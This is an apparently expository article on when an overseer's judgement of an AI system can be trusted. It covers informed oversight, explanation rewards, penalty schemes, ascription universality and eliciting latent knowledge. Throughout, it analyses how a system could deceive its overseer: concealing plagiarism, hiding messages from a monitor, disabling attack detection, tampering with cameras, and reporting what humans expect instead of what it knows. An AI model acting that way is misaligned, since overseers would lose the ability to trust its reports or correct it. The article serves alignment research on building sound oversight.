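# When can an overseer's judgement of an AI system be trusted?

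## Why an able overseer can still misjudge a system

Oversight of an AI system means judging what the system does, so that someone can train it, decide whether to release it, or stop it while it runs. The principal is the person or organisation the system acts for, such as a hospital that uses a program to summarise patient records. The overseer judges the system's behaviour for the principal, and may be one person, a team, another AI system or a mixture of these. The system takes in a request or a situation and returns an output, such as an answer, code, a plan or a long series of actions on a computer.

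*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the overseer's older task as checking a single output, such as a prediction or a risk score, for correctness. An agent that runs on a language model, by contrast, takes many steps without a person involved in each. It often splits the work among several models that plan, execute and evaluate, and information that the overseer needs can become hidden before anyone sees a result. Scalable oversight methods aim to keep an overseer's judgements accurate as systems become more capable than the overseer.

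The overseer's judgement also shapes the system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of turning a language model into an assistant, people compare the model's outputs and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons to predict which output a rater would prefer. They then adjust the first model, over many rounds, to make outputs with a high predicted rating more likely. The system therefore learns the raters' systematic errors along with their good judgement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, gives the example of reward models that have come to favour longer answers over better ones. Raters may have been looking for informative answers, which tend to be long, or they may have judged by length when they were tired or could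 not follow the content.

A more intelligent overseer with more time might avoid errors of that sort. In 2016, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend), described a problem that extra intelligence and time do not solve.

### The informed oversight problem

Christiano's model has two agents. System A receives an input x and produces an output y. Overseer B sees both and returns a score B(x, y), its estimate of the output's true value U(x, y). Training then searches for a version of A that earns high scores from B. The aim is for A to make U as high as it can, and the informed oversight problem is the difficulty of achieving this through B's scores. Christiano assumes that B is more capable than A.

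For ideal reasoners, B's advantage would be enough. Suppose that B has at least all the information that A has, and effortlessly draws every conclusion that follows from it. Then, by a basic rule of probability, A's expectation of B's estimate of U equals A's own expectation of U. If A believes an output is bad, A must also expect B to mark it down, so a system that pursues the score also pursues the value. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a short reference entry on the problem, states the requirement that B's score be an "efficient" estimate relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot predict which way the score will err.

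The argument fails for real reasoners because they have limited time and computing power. As jessicat points out, A may have thoughts while choosing y that B does not. B might well have had those thoughts if it had started from the same place, but it starts from the finished output.

Christiano uses plagiarism as an example. An overseer gives a system a library and asks it for an original critical analysis, and the system copies from one book. The system only needed to open that book, but the overseer has to find out which one it was, and the library is far too large to read while scoring. If the library holds a million books and the overseer reads a thousand for every one the system opens, the overseer has a one in a thousand chance of finding the source.

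The entry by jessicat gives a cleaner example, using a one-way function, which is easy to compute but, so far as anyone knows, infeasible to run backwards. Cryptographers treat SHA-256, a standard tool of computer security, as one. Call the function O, and suppose that the principal values a string y if it equals O(111x) for some x, meaning that y is the output for an input that begins with three ones. A picks an x, quickly computes O(111x) and hands over the result. B sees what looks like a random string. To learn whether it has the right form, B would have to run O backwards or try one x after another, and if x is 100 bits long there are about 10³⁰ of them. Making B a thousand times faster would help only as much as shortening x by about ten bits, to 90.

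In a second version, the principal values strings that do not have the form O(111x) for any short x. A should produce a random string, but B cannot tell whether it did. This represents the problem of detecting hidden messages. B may want pictures of cats with no messages concealed in them, but if it cannot tell which pictures are clean, it has to give them all the same score. According to *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI alignment, the time needed to embed a message may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, while the time needed to detect one grows exponentially. The talk adds that a system can have this advantage while being less intelligent than a human.

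Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, but this usually depends on having the right evidence. Shah and colleagues compare the use of human raters to the relation between two classes of problems in computer science, P (problems with easily found solutions) and NP (problems with easily verified ones), since a rater can often recognise a good answer without being able to write it. In another of jessicat's examples, however, A solves a Sudoku puzzle and outputs only part of the solution. B is better at Sudoku than A, but most of the solutions it finds disagree with A's fragment, so it cannot tell whether the fragment belongs to any full solution. B could check this quickly if it had the rest of A's grid.

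A comment on the Arbital copy of *Informed oversight* sorts the examples by this feature. In the Sudoku case and the first one-way case, A can prove that an output is good by handing over the full grid or the string x, and B can get A to do so by rewarding only outputs that come with a proof. In the hidden-message case and the second one-way case, there is no short proof that an output is good, only a short proof that it is bad, which only A can give and which A would lose by giving. The comment adds that realistic tasks will offer many arguments for and against an output, so the difficulty is in eliciting the arguments against it.

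### Why the problem is not confined to toy cases

Christiano holds that any system trained by reward needs some solution to this problem. His argument assumes little more than that a system can distinguish two outputs to which the overseer gives the same score. The reward then doesn't favour the better output, and training pushes towards the worse one if it is easier to produce or looks slightly more attractive. A system can plausibly have information its overseer lacks, because training adjusts it over many examples and tends to build in whatever regularities help it score well. The overseer could study the same examples but might not find the same regularities.

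An overseer could refuse to reward anything whose merits they do not understand. That gives up much of the benefit of an able system, because its extra understanding is never rewarded and so never used, and a developer who took this precaution would fall behind developers who did not. The overseer could instead reward results. In Christiano's later example, a system protects a computer network and receives a high reward whenever the owner sees no sign of an attack. The system could get this reward by disabling the means of detecting attacks, since the owner's record would then look the same as if the network were secure.

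The argument shows that an incentive is missing. It does not show that a given system will find the harmful output, or prefer it once found, and the gap may be too small to matter when the overseer checks simple work. Experiments are needed to measure how often trained systems exploit the gap. Even so, the argument shows that we cannot infer that a system is doing its best from high marks given by a cleverer judge.

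### Paying for explanations

The overseer, B, could inspect the internal workings of the system, A, as well as its output. That would give B the information it lacks, but B would need to understand how those workings represent things, and jessicat wanted a solution with weaker requirements. Another idea in the same entry is to make A generate its string by a provably random procedure. This solves the second one-way case but does little for problems that differ much from it.

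Christiano considered a more general repair, which rewards A for explaining itself. A delivers a report with each output, and its reward becomes B + λ·Info, where Info measures how much the report told the overseer and λ is the weight on it. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, describes two ways this can fail when a good explanation would lower the output's score. The system either withholds the explanation or switches to outputs that are easy to explain, whether or not they are good. An example with invented numbers for the essay task shows how there can be no value of λ that avoids both failures.

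| What A delivers | B's score | Info | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| An original essay of decent quality | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 + 0.1λ |
| A brilliant copied essay, source concealed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same copied essay, source disclosed | 0 | 1 | λ |

If λ is below 1, the system gets the most reward by plagiarising and concealing it. If λ is above 1, it does best to plagiarise and then confess in full, because a confession is highly informative and an original essay leaves little to report. No value of λ makes writing an original essay the most rewarded option. With other numbers, some range of λ would, but the overseer would have to know that range, which depends on what the system can conceal.

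Saunders proposes letting the overseer learn. B scores each output using every explanation it has received so far, and Info counts only new information. The first time A copies a book and discloses how, it receives both rewards. The next time, B recognises the trick and the report contains nothing new, so the copied essay receives no reward whether or not A discloses the copying. A now does better by writing the original essay, which scores 0.8. Because each task is a separate episode, A also has no reason to do badly on one task in order to do well on a later one.

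Under the scheme, each explanation has to teach B something about a whole class of deceptions, since learning about one stolen book helps little in a library of a million. Saunders concedes that the scheme can't handle deceptions with no such general explanation. He also expects delays, because a system may be able to carry out a deception some time before it can explain it. In the meantime, nobody can detect that anything is wrong. Training is also harder because each type of explanation is rewarded only once.

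*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* attributes part of the problem to ties. If many strategies look good to B, A can choose among them arbitrarily, and some will be bad. This would not happen if B's scores had a single peak and any strategy that differed much from it scored lower. The post proposes adding an entropy-maximisation objective to deal with ties. In the essay example, though, the bad output scores strictly higher than the good one, which is a harder problem than a tie.

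### Rare checks and heavy penalties

An overseer that cannot check everything can check a little at random and punish severely. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, takes this principle from Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain. In the plagiarism case, the overseer compares the AI's essay with a random set of books. If the overseer finds copying, the AI receives a large negative reward. Otherwise, the AI receives its ordinary score.

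Suppose a system gains 1 from misconduct that goes undetected, and the overseer detects misconduct with probability 0.01. If caught, the system loses the gain and receives a penalty P. The expected reward for misconduct is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × P, which is negative once P exceeds 99. (If the system kept its gain even when caught, P would have to exceed 100.) A system that expects at least zero from honest work then has no reason to cheat, even though it would get away with it 99 times out of 100. The same is true for any detection probability above zero, provided the penalty is large enough.

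The proposal assumes, first, that the overseer can describe in advance a collection of hints, such as sets of books, that always includes at least one that can expose the misconduct. This is reasonable for plagiarism from a known library. For misconduct in general, Saunders suggests drawing random locations from a record of the system's memory as it ran, or even random strings of text, hoping that one describes the deception. Most such strings would be meaningless, and some might lead B to conclude that a harmless output was forbidden.

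The second assumption is that the system correctly models the reward it faces, which it may not do when penalties are rare. Suppose a system learns only from rewards it has received, and plagiarism is detected 1% of the time. After plagiarising a hundred times, the system has a 37% chance of never having been penalised, in which case it will have learned that plagiarism is rewarded. The problem is far worse at smaller probabilities. If the overseer has to guess a string of 100 bits, as it might in the one-way case, the penalty must be around 10³⁰, and training will end long before it is ever applied.

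Heavy penalties also hit some honest work by mistake. If a penalty of 100 falls on one honest output in a thousand, honest work loses 0.1 on average, a tenth of what misconduct stood to gain. If false alarms are as common as true ones, the penalty no longer separates honest work from cheating. In a related example from Saunders, a system that must choose between writing about Shakespeare and writing about an obscure blog post may prefer the blog post, because so many books discuss Shakespeare that it might repeat one of them by accident. Under this reward, a system unsure whether an output is forbidden also does better by choosing outputs whose faults would be hard to find. It still avoids what it knows to be forbidden, but the penalty scheme lowers the overseer's detection rate.

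Scaling the penalty to the actual probability of detection in each case would remove both distortions, because A's expected loss would depend only on how likely it was to be doing something forbidden. B does not know that probability, so Saunders uses a lower bound for it, which keeps the deterrent against known misconduct and removes part of the over-caution. The scheme is therefore a partial solution for a task like plagiarism from a fixed library, but describing the collection of hints for an open-ended task is nearly as hard as the original problem.

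### Google DeepMind's version of the condition

Google DeepMind adopted the term "informed oversight" in its 2025 strategy and turned the problem into a standard for overseers to meet. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned if its outputs cause harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it is present somewhere in the system or its training. Oversight is informed, in their sense, if the overseer knows everything that the system "knew" when it produced an output and is always correct in endorsing the output. Such oversight would therefore rule out misalignment.

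"Knew" here includes rules of thumb that training has built into the system, much as a person's unconscious biases would count as part of what the person knows. It also includes any factor that the system cannot put into words but that researchers could train a probe (a small classifier that reads the system's internal activity) to detect. This broad sense is meant to cover cases like one that Shah and colleagues imagine, in which a trading system earns rewards for making money and penalties for being caught at insider trading. Training might select a system that sincerely believes its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it has forgotten the fraud. Such a system knows of nothing wrong in the narrow sense, but under their broader one the fault in the rewards counts as an intrinsic reason, and the system counts as misaligned. Christiano later tried to define precisely what it means to know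 everything a system knows, which he called ascription universality.

Correct endorsement is a separate condition, and no amount of information can guarantee it. A fully informed rater can still favour answers that flatter their own opinions. For practical work, Shah and colleagues set a more modest goal. They consider one input and output at a time, and ask for feedback as good as a human would give if they understood all the system's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. They give the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify it, but if a second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly judge whether the flaw is real. Debate, in which two copies of a system attack each other's outputs before a judge, builds on this idea. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some reasons have no short explanation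 in words, and that the feedback should take account of those too.

Shah and colleagues do not expect an overseer to catch harms that the system itself does not foresee. A system asked to design a new compound might produce something with destructive properties that nobody anticipated, like ice-nine, the substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that turns all water it touches to ice. An overseer who knew everything the system knew would still approve the compound. *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (johnswentworth, 2022) makes the same point. Shah and colleagues class such cases as mistakes, consider severe harm from them much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, and leave them to other measures, such as staged deployment and independent safety checks on a system's actions. Still, they name the invention of harmful technologies as one of two settings where a mistake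 could most plausibly be severe. The exemption matters because research at the edge of human knowledge is also a setting where principals will most want a system more capable than they are.

Shah and colleagues leave open how hard the standard is to meet. The possibilities they allow for range from present methods of human feedback being largely sufficient to nobody being able to effectively oversee a system with superhuman ability.

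### What a guarantee can promise

A guarantee about oversight is a claim that the overseer's verdict will be right if certain conditions hold. Theorists distinguish two ways a verdict can be wrong. A procedure is complete if it accepts a correct claim that someone honestly defends, and sound if it rejects an incorrect claim however cleverly someone defends it. Neither property is enough alone, because an overseer could be sound by rejecting every claim or complete by accepting every claim.

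The one-way functions show when an overseer can have both completeness and soundness. If the principal wants a string of the form O(111x), B can ask for x, compute O(111x) once and compare the result with the string. An honest system always passes this check and a dishonest one always fails. If the principal wants a string without that form, an honest system has no evidence to offer. An overseer who insists on proof will then reject good outputs, which reduces completeness, and one who accepts outputs on trust will let bad ones through, which reduces soundness. Much of the theory of oversight is about making cases of the second kind more like the first, for instance by giving another party a reason to produce the evidence against a claim.

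Guarantees also differ in how many cases they cover. An average-case guarantee means that verdicts are right most of the time over a specified range of cases. A worst-case guarantee covers every case in its scope, including those an adversary would choose. Ordinary training optimizes average performance, and Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that this can fail to control rare events. An assistant that is generally safe may still, once, suggest something catastrophic. Researchers usually estimate that risk by searching for inputs that produce the catastrophe, but there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

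An overseer's average accuracy is an especially weak guide when the system chooses what the overseer sees. Suppose an overseer wrongly gives top marks to one bad output in every thousand outputs drawn at random, which is 99.9% accuracy on this measure. If a system searches 10,000 candidates for those with the highest scores, on average ten of the candidates will be bad outputs with top marks, and the chance that there are none is less than one in 20,000. If good outputs seldom get top marks, most of what the search returns will be the overseer's mistakes. The overseer still judges random outputs well, but the search gives it outputs from a different distribution, on which its accuracy was never measured.

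Every guarantee also rests on assumptions, which can be false even when the proof is valid. Saunders's penalty deters only if at least one hint in the collection exposes the fault. The claim that B cannot check a string without x depends on O being hard to invert, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Informed oversight in Google DeepMind's sense rules out misalignment only if the overseer's endorsements are always correct, and nobody can claim that of a human judge.

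## Arguments that the overseer must know what the system knows

Google DeepMind's standard requires the overseer to know everything the system knows. To apply it, we need a way to say what software knows and a way to tell whether an overseer knows at least as much. Christiano proposed both in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He was thinking of debate and iterated amplification, two methods by which AI systems could help people oversee a more capable system. In iterated amplification, people split a hard question into easier ones, pass these to AI assistants, and train new assistants to imitate the whole team. Both methods might fail if some reasoning works well but no team of people, however large, can understand it. A system that reasoned this way could know things its overseers could not learn.

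### Comparing what two systems know

The definition compares a question-answering system, A, with an arbitrary computation, C. The overseer uses A, which might be a debate with a human judge. C is whatever needs oversight, such as a neural network or the process that trains one.

To find out what A believes, we ask it. If we ask whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, and A answers "probably", we say A believes this is probably true. This would not work for someone who lies or speaks another language. But an overseer can only use what A is able to tell it, so A's answers are the right thing to look at for this purpose.

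C may not answer questions at all, so we have to infer its beliefs from what it does, and Christiano describes several ways to do this. We can assume that a chess program is trying to win, and work out what it must believe about a position to choose its move. We can also look at how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for some large number, and would have output 0 if the number had not been prime, we can say it knows the number is prime. Christiano is not sure that anyone can make this precise, because it depends on what would have happened if a mathematical truth had been false. If a program answers differently in Spanish and in English, we can ascribe two sets of beliefs to it.

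Christiano requires A to know at least as much as C under every reasonable procedure of this kind, including odd ones, such as treating the chess program as if it were trying to play like a human. His informal test is that a procedure must not do the hard work itself. For example, a procedure that factorised large numbers and then credited the answers to a thermostat would fail.

The last step is to compare the two sets of beliefs, but we can't require A to be more accurate than C about everything. Suppose C gives a 30% chance of rain, and A, which has also seen dark clouds, gives 60%. If the day stays dry, C's forecast was closer, even though A was better informed and reasoned well.

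Christiano therefore judges both sets of beliefs from a third point of view, which is our own. Let E[X] be our expectation of a quantity X. For a yes-or-no question, this is the probability we give to "yes". Let E₁ be A's beliefs and E₂ the beliefs we ascribe to C. Then E₁ epistemically dominates E₂ if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

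The left side is our estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is our estimate, after learning Φ, of E₁'s estimate of X. If the two sides are always equal, nothing we could learn about the two sets of beliefs would give us a reason to depart from E₁'s estimate.

The equation holds in this invented example. Let X be 1 if a valve is faulty and 0 if it is sound, with both equally likely at the start. E₂ has seen one test result, which is nine times as likely for a faulty valve as for a sound one, so E₂'s estimate of the probability of a fault is 0.9. E₁ has seen that result and a second one, which is 36 times as likely for a sound valve as for a faulty one. The odds of a fault are now 9 to 36, or 1 to 4, so E₁'s estimate is 0.2. We have seen neither result, but we know which tests each side has seen and that both reason correctly. If we are told both estimates, ours is 0.2. E₂'s higher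 estimate does not raise ours, because E₁ has already taken account of the result behind it.

Now suppose someone has tossed a fair coin, and E₂ has seen how it landed but E₁ has not. X is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If we learn that E₂ gives heads a probability above 0.9, our estimate of X rises to nearly 1, but we still expect E₁'s estimate to be 0.5. The two sides differ, so E₁ does not dominate E₂. If we had learned nothing about E₂, both sides would have been 0.5 and the failure would not have shown, which is why the definition covers every simple fact Φ. The definition also covers every X, so E₁ fails to dominate E₂ if there is even one such coin that only E₂ has seen, however much more E₁ knows about everything else. The same problem arises when a system conceals which book it copied an essay from, because the system knows which book it was and the overseer does not.

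Φ must be simple in the technical sense that, whenever it is true, we can confirm it from a finite number of the two sides' estimates, read to a limited precision. Christiano regards this as the minimum requirement for avoiding paradoxes of self-reference. He adds that the definition becomes tricky when X is about E₁'s own behaviour. For instance, E₁ has no good answer if X is the statement that E₁ gives X a probability below one half.

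No fixed A can dominate every computation, because some computations will always have more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore lets A grow with its task and writes A[C] for the version that matches C. A family of such systems is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C, whichever reasonable procedure we use to ascribe beliefs to C. He hopes that A[C] needs only slightly more power than C. In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, and its parts work perfectly, as when the debaters in a debate argue perfectly. In the practical version, A[C] can also use C as a hint. For example, the debaters might share the internal activity of a neural network throughout its training. Christiano doubts that any of the practical schemes he lists is universal without some further mechanism.

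### A guarantee from our own point of view

Domination depends on E, our beliefs. If an overseer is universal in Christiano's sense, we believe it is better informed than the system, but we may be wrong. Christiano thinks this is enough because the guarantee is meant to address our worries about a capable system, which arise because we can see how it might use knowledge that the overseer lacks. Suppose C proposes a computer design with a backdoor. If we accept that A[C] dominates C, we also expect A[C] to know about the backdoor if it would really work. The same applies if C tries to exploit a predictable flaw in A's reasoning, such as a habit of overlooking certain consequences.

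C could still succeed by luck, for instance by acting on an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be true. Domination only means that we have no reason to expect this. Luck is a more serious problem if a search tries a great many computations and keeps one that happens to fool A. Christiano therefore counts the search as part of C, so that A has to dominate the whole process. Training a neural network is such a search, so an overseer who examined only the finished network would be applying the condition to only part of C.

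The argument removes one reason for expecting harm but leaves open the possibility of harm we have not thought of. The guarantee it gives also depends on a person's beliefs. Engineers at Google might correctly conclude, from what they believe, that their system serves its users well, while a user with other beliefs disagrees. Christiano accepts this because it is true of any product.

A less convenient consequence is that E₁ must know every fact that we know. If we have just thought of a random number, A cannot dominate anything from our point of view unless it knows the number too. A commenter on Christiano's post proposed requiring only that learning Φ should not change our estimate of X once we know E₁[X]. Christiano replied with a counterexample. Suppose that we know a bit Y and E₁ does not. E₁ and E₂ know two quantities, Z₀ and Z₁, that we do not. X equals Z₀ if Y is 0 and Z₁ if Y is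 1. Say that Y is 1, Z₀ is 0 and Z₁ is 1. E₁ does not know which quantity X equals, so its estimate of X is 0.5. If we then learn that E₂'s estimate of Z₁ is 1, our estimate of X changes to 1. The proposed condition therefore fails, even though E₁ knows everything that E₂ knows.

### Reasoning that is hard to match

Christiano argues that an overseer cannot ignore reasoning just because nobody understands it, since we may still have grounds to trust it. His example is a program that searches for a simple image classifier, keeps one that labels a large set of training pictures correctly, and runs it on a new picture. We may have no idea how the classifier works, but its record gives us reason to expect it to be right again. If we ascribe to it the belief that the new picture contains a curve typical of dogs, we expect that belief to be accurate too. A universal overseer must therefore be able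 to work out whatever the classifier has worked out. How hard this is depends on how the classifier reasons.

Suppose the system deduces its conclusions from axioms, such as the rules of poker and the rule that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he lies. The overseer can follow the deductions and calculate how probable the past data would be if the axioms were true. If the axioms make the data much more probable, the axioms themselves become more probable by Bayes' rule. The overseer can then accept them and follow the system's deductions to any new conclusion.

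If the program simulates a physical situation instead, the overseer can test the simulation's laws against past data in the same way, but it then has to interpret the result. An atom-by-atom simulation of a room containing Alice and Bob implies a great deal about them, but the program only stores the positions of atoms. The overseer needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, which states how arrangements of atoms correspond to facts about people. He hopes that finding this hypothesis is not much harder than finding the physics, because physics that explains facts about people must already contain part of the connection.

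Christiano worries most about reasoning that works but is alien to humans. His example is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise. It fills in a large table whose rows and columns list the same uncertain statements. Each entry represents the probability that the row's statement and the column's statement are both true. The entries must respect known facts. For instance, if statements i and j together imply k, the entry for i and j cannot exceed the entry for i and k. Among the tables that satisfy these constraints, the program chooses the one with the largest determinant (a number computed from all the entries) and reads the forecast off one corner.

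If the forecasts are good, the other entries probably contain information too. The program does not label the rows, so to recover that information the overseer has to search for an assignment of statements to rows. Christiano thinks that a careful reasoner could come to trust the right assignment because it would explain both why the constraints fit known facts and why the forecasts succeed. He calls this discussion speculative, and knows of no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that would cover the case. He does not want to rely on an argument for why the method works, because such an argument could be much harder to find than the method itself, and may not exist for some methods.

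He is more hopeful about a system that designs another system. If a process f in C writes a new process g, we trust g because we trust f and f had reasons to expect g to work. An overseer that dominates f knows those reasons and can start from them when judging g.

### Objections to the definition

Christiano says the largest gap in his definition is the word "reasonable". He relies on examples to show what he means, and argues that absurd ascriptions do no harm. For example, ascribing beliefs about what will please God to a program that adds numbers doesn't make the program harder to dominate. C is hard to dominate because it does work that makes its beliefs accurate. This argument covers absurd ascriptions but not borderline ones. In the case of Alice and Bob, Christiano assumes that some reasonable procedure ascribes beliefs about them to the simulation, and the difficulty of the case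 depends on that assumption. Nobody could prove that an overseer is universal without first settling which borderline ascriptions are reasonable.

Another commenter argued that we cannot recover beliefs from behaviour at all. The commenter had shown earlier that behaviour does not determine an agent's preferences, even if we favour simple explanations, and expected the same for beliefs. A chess player who gives away a queen may have misjudged the position or may have wanted to lose. If behaviour fits several explanations, we would be prescribing beliefs to the agent rather than discovering them. Christiano, answering a similar question, said that he assumes no fact of the matter about what a system believes. The overseer has to do at least as well as every reasonable interpretation, so nobody has to identify the correct one. (Identifiability theorems give conditions under which feedback does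 single out one interpretation.) This avoids the objection, but nobody has specified which interpretations count as reasonable.

The objection about vantage points applies in practice when a designer tries to keep human judges reliable. The designer might show them only short and simple inputs, because people may behave badly when they face strange or very complex ones. But some knowledge can be used only on large inputs, so the restricted judges no longer know everything that we know. We would have to assess them from an equally restricted point of view, and a commenter asked why anyone should trust that. Christiano replied with an analogy. Suppose you became convinced that, if you didn't know much chemistry, you would expect an AI system to turn out well. He thinks you should be fairly reassured, even though the system might still cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would have foreseen.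 This defence is weak if the system's work is chemistry. Christiano also called the problem an artefact of a deficient definition. He expected a better one to rest on justified belief, which philosophers have studied at length without reaching an account he considers adequate.

A shorter statement of ascription universality, which has caused confusion, calls a system universal if its explicit beliefs contain as much information as any other beliefs we could ascribe to it. *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* points out that a streetlight with a light sensor meets this description. If we read "on" as the belief that it is dark, the streetlight has no further beliefs to find. It would still be useless as an overseer, because the full definition requires an overseer to be able to know whatever any other system knows.

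### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center, presents a narrower and more concrete version of the problem. Its example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. The building has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner cannot operate it, so an AI system does. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage should look good to people.

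The search may find actions that swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show a false picture. The predicted footage then looks perfect and people approve the plan. But the predictor must have taken the tampering into account to predict that footage correctly, so the system contains information about the tampering that its output doesn't show. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. The owner could add more cameras, but a capable enough system might find a plan that fools them all. Christiano and colleagues also think it is unnecessarily dangerous to rely on ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

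They would rather ask the system whether the diamond is still there. An honest "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the theft would work. To get answers, a developer can add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. The obvious way to train the reporter is to use scenes simple enough for people to know the right answer, and hope that it will also answer truthfully about harder ones.

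Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculation that represents the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the predicted footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
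|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond sits untouched | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | No | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A thief tampers clumsily with the camera | No | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| The system tampers in a way no person could notice | No | "No" | "Yes" | No |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which is missing from the training data because nobody can supply the right label. They give the same answers on everything else and receive the same score, so training on that score doesn't favor the honest one. Mistakes by the people who label the data favor the human simulator, because it is marked right for reproducing a mistake while the direct translator is marked wrong for giving the true answer.

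To make the example precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The human's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator copies only the footage and the actions into the human's net and uses that net to infer the rest. Real networks are messier, but they argue that a training method should at least work in this simple case.

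### Looking for data that separates the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues test training methods with a game. A builder proposes a method, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which it produces a bad reporter. One coherent situation defeats the method, even if it is unlikely. A defeat therefore doesn't show that training would produce a human simulator. The method might still work on every system anyone builds, but we would have no argument in advance that it does.

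The builder's first improvement is to have the operator, who plans the tampering, supply the labels. Suppose that the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer is then penalized for contradicting the operator's correct label. But a reporter could instead simulate a more thorough human who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would match the operator's labels every time and still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

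AI assistants could teach people such facts, but Christiano and colleagues argue that this might take too much compute, even if debate, amplification and similar methods work as well as anyone could hope. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, builds in whatever improves the network's predictions, whether or not anyone could explain it. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. A model that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train. This matters for universality, because Christiano had hoped in 2019 that an overseer would need to be only slightly more powerful than the system. If acquiring knowledge with an explanation takes much more compute than acquiring it without one, such an overseer can't keep up. The argument shows that this gap is possible but doesn't establish its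 size.

The builder can then let people adopt whichever Bayes net predicts the footage best, even if they would never have discovered it themselves. That net may have no variable for a diamond or a robber, so people could use it to predict the footage but not to tell whether the diamond was safe. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. The simulation of Alice and Bob presented the same difficulty.

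Better data did not rule out the human simulator, so Christiano and colleagues tried adding penalties that would make it score worse than the direct translator.

- **A penalty for complexity.** The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which may make it the more complex of the two. But if the predictor's net is large enough, translating from it becomes more complex still.
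- **A penalty for computing time.** The direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. This helps only if the training questions are hard enough for the reuse to save time, and Christiano and colleagues left it open whether someone could design such a dataset.
- **A penalty for relying on the last steps of the prediction.** The human simulator needs the finished footage, while the fate of the diamond is settled earlier. But if a thief disables the camera before stealing anything, what a person will believe may be settled even before the theft.
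- **A penalty for working with many different predictors.** A direct translator fits only one predictor. A human simulator could pass by checking that it has the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise.

One proposal is to compare a reporter's answers across many inputs, since a reporter that mentions tampering only when a person could see it might answer inconsistently. A counterexample is a bad reporter that makes its answers look consistent.

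The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new proposals. Some would have detected a human simulator by testing whether it was useful for predicting people. The Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample, an obfuscated human simulator, whose model of human judgement is so scrambled that the simulator does badly on other tasks that involve predicting people. Unscrambling the model could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, so the test could not distinguish this simulator from an honest translator.

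### Explanations for an algorithm to read

The Alignment Research Center has since worked on a way to learn about a network without relying on what a trained reporter says. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as combining mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its outputs, with formal verification, which proves that a program has a given property. A heuristic explanation is a mathematical account of why a network behaves as it does. The Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows the explanation to be as long and as incomprehensible to people as the network, provided that an algorithm can use it to estimate how the network will behave.

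Such estimates would be most useful for rare catastrophes, which a random sample of inputs is unlikely to include. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, and someone would need around 10¹⁸ samples to see it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each from about a million samples and multiply the results.

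The Alignment Research Center turned this idea into a general claim, the matching sampling principle. It concerns a network with parameters θ whose output M depends on a context c and a random input x. The claim is that an estimator G exists which, given a short explanation π of the network, satisfies

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]]

The left side is the estimator's average squared error, and the right side is the error expected from running the network on 1/ε² random inputs, where Var is the variance of the output across inputs. G may take about as long as those runs. The context is there to prevent cheating. If the estimator had to answer only one question, the explanation could just state the answer, but no short explanation can list the answers for every context.

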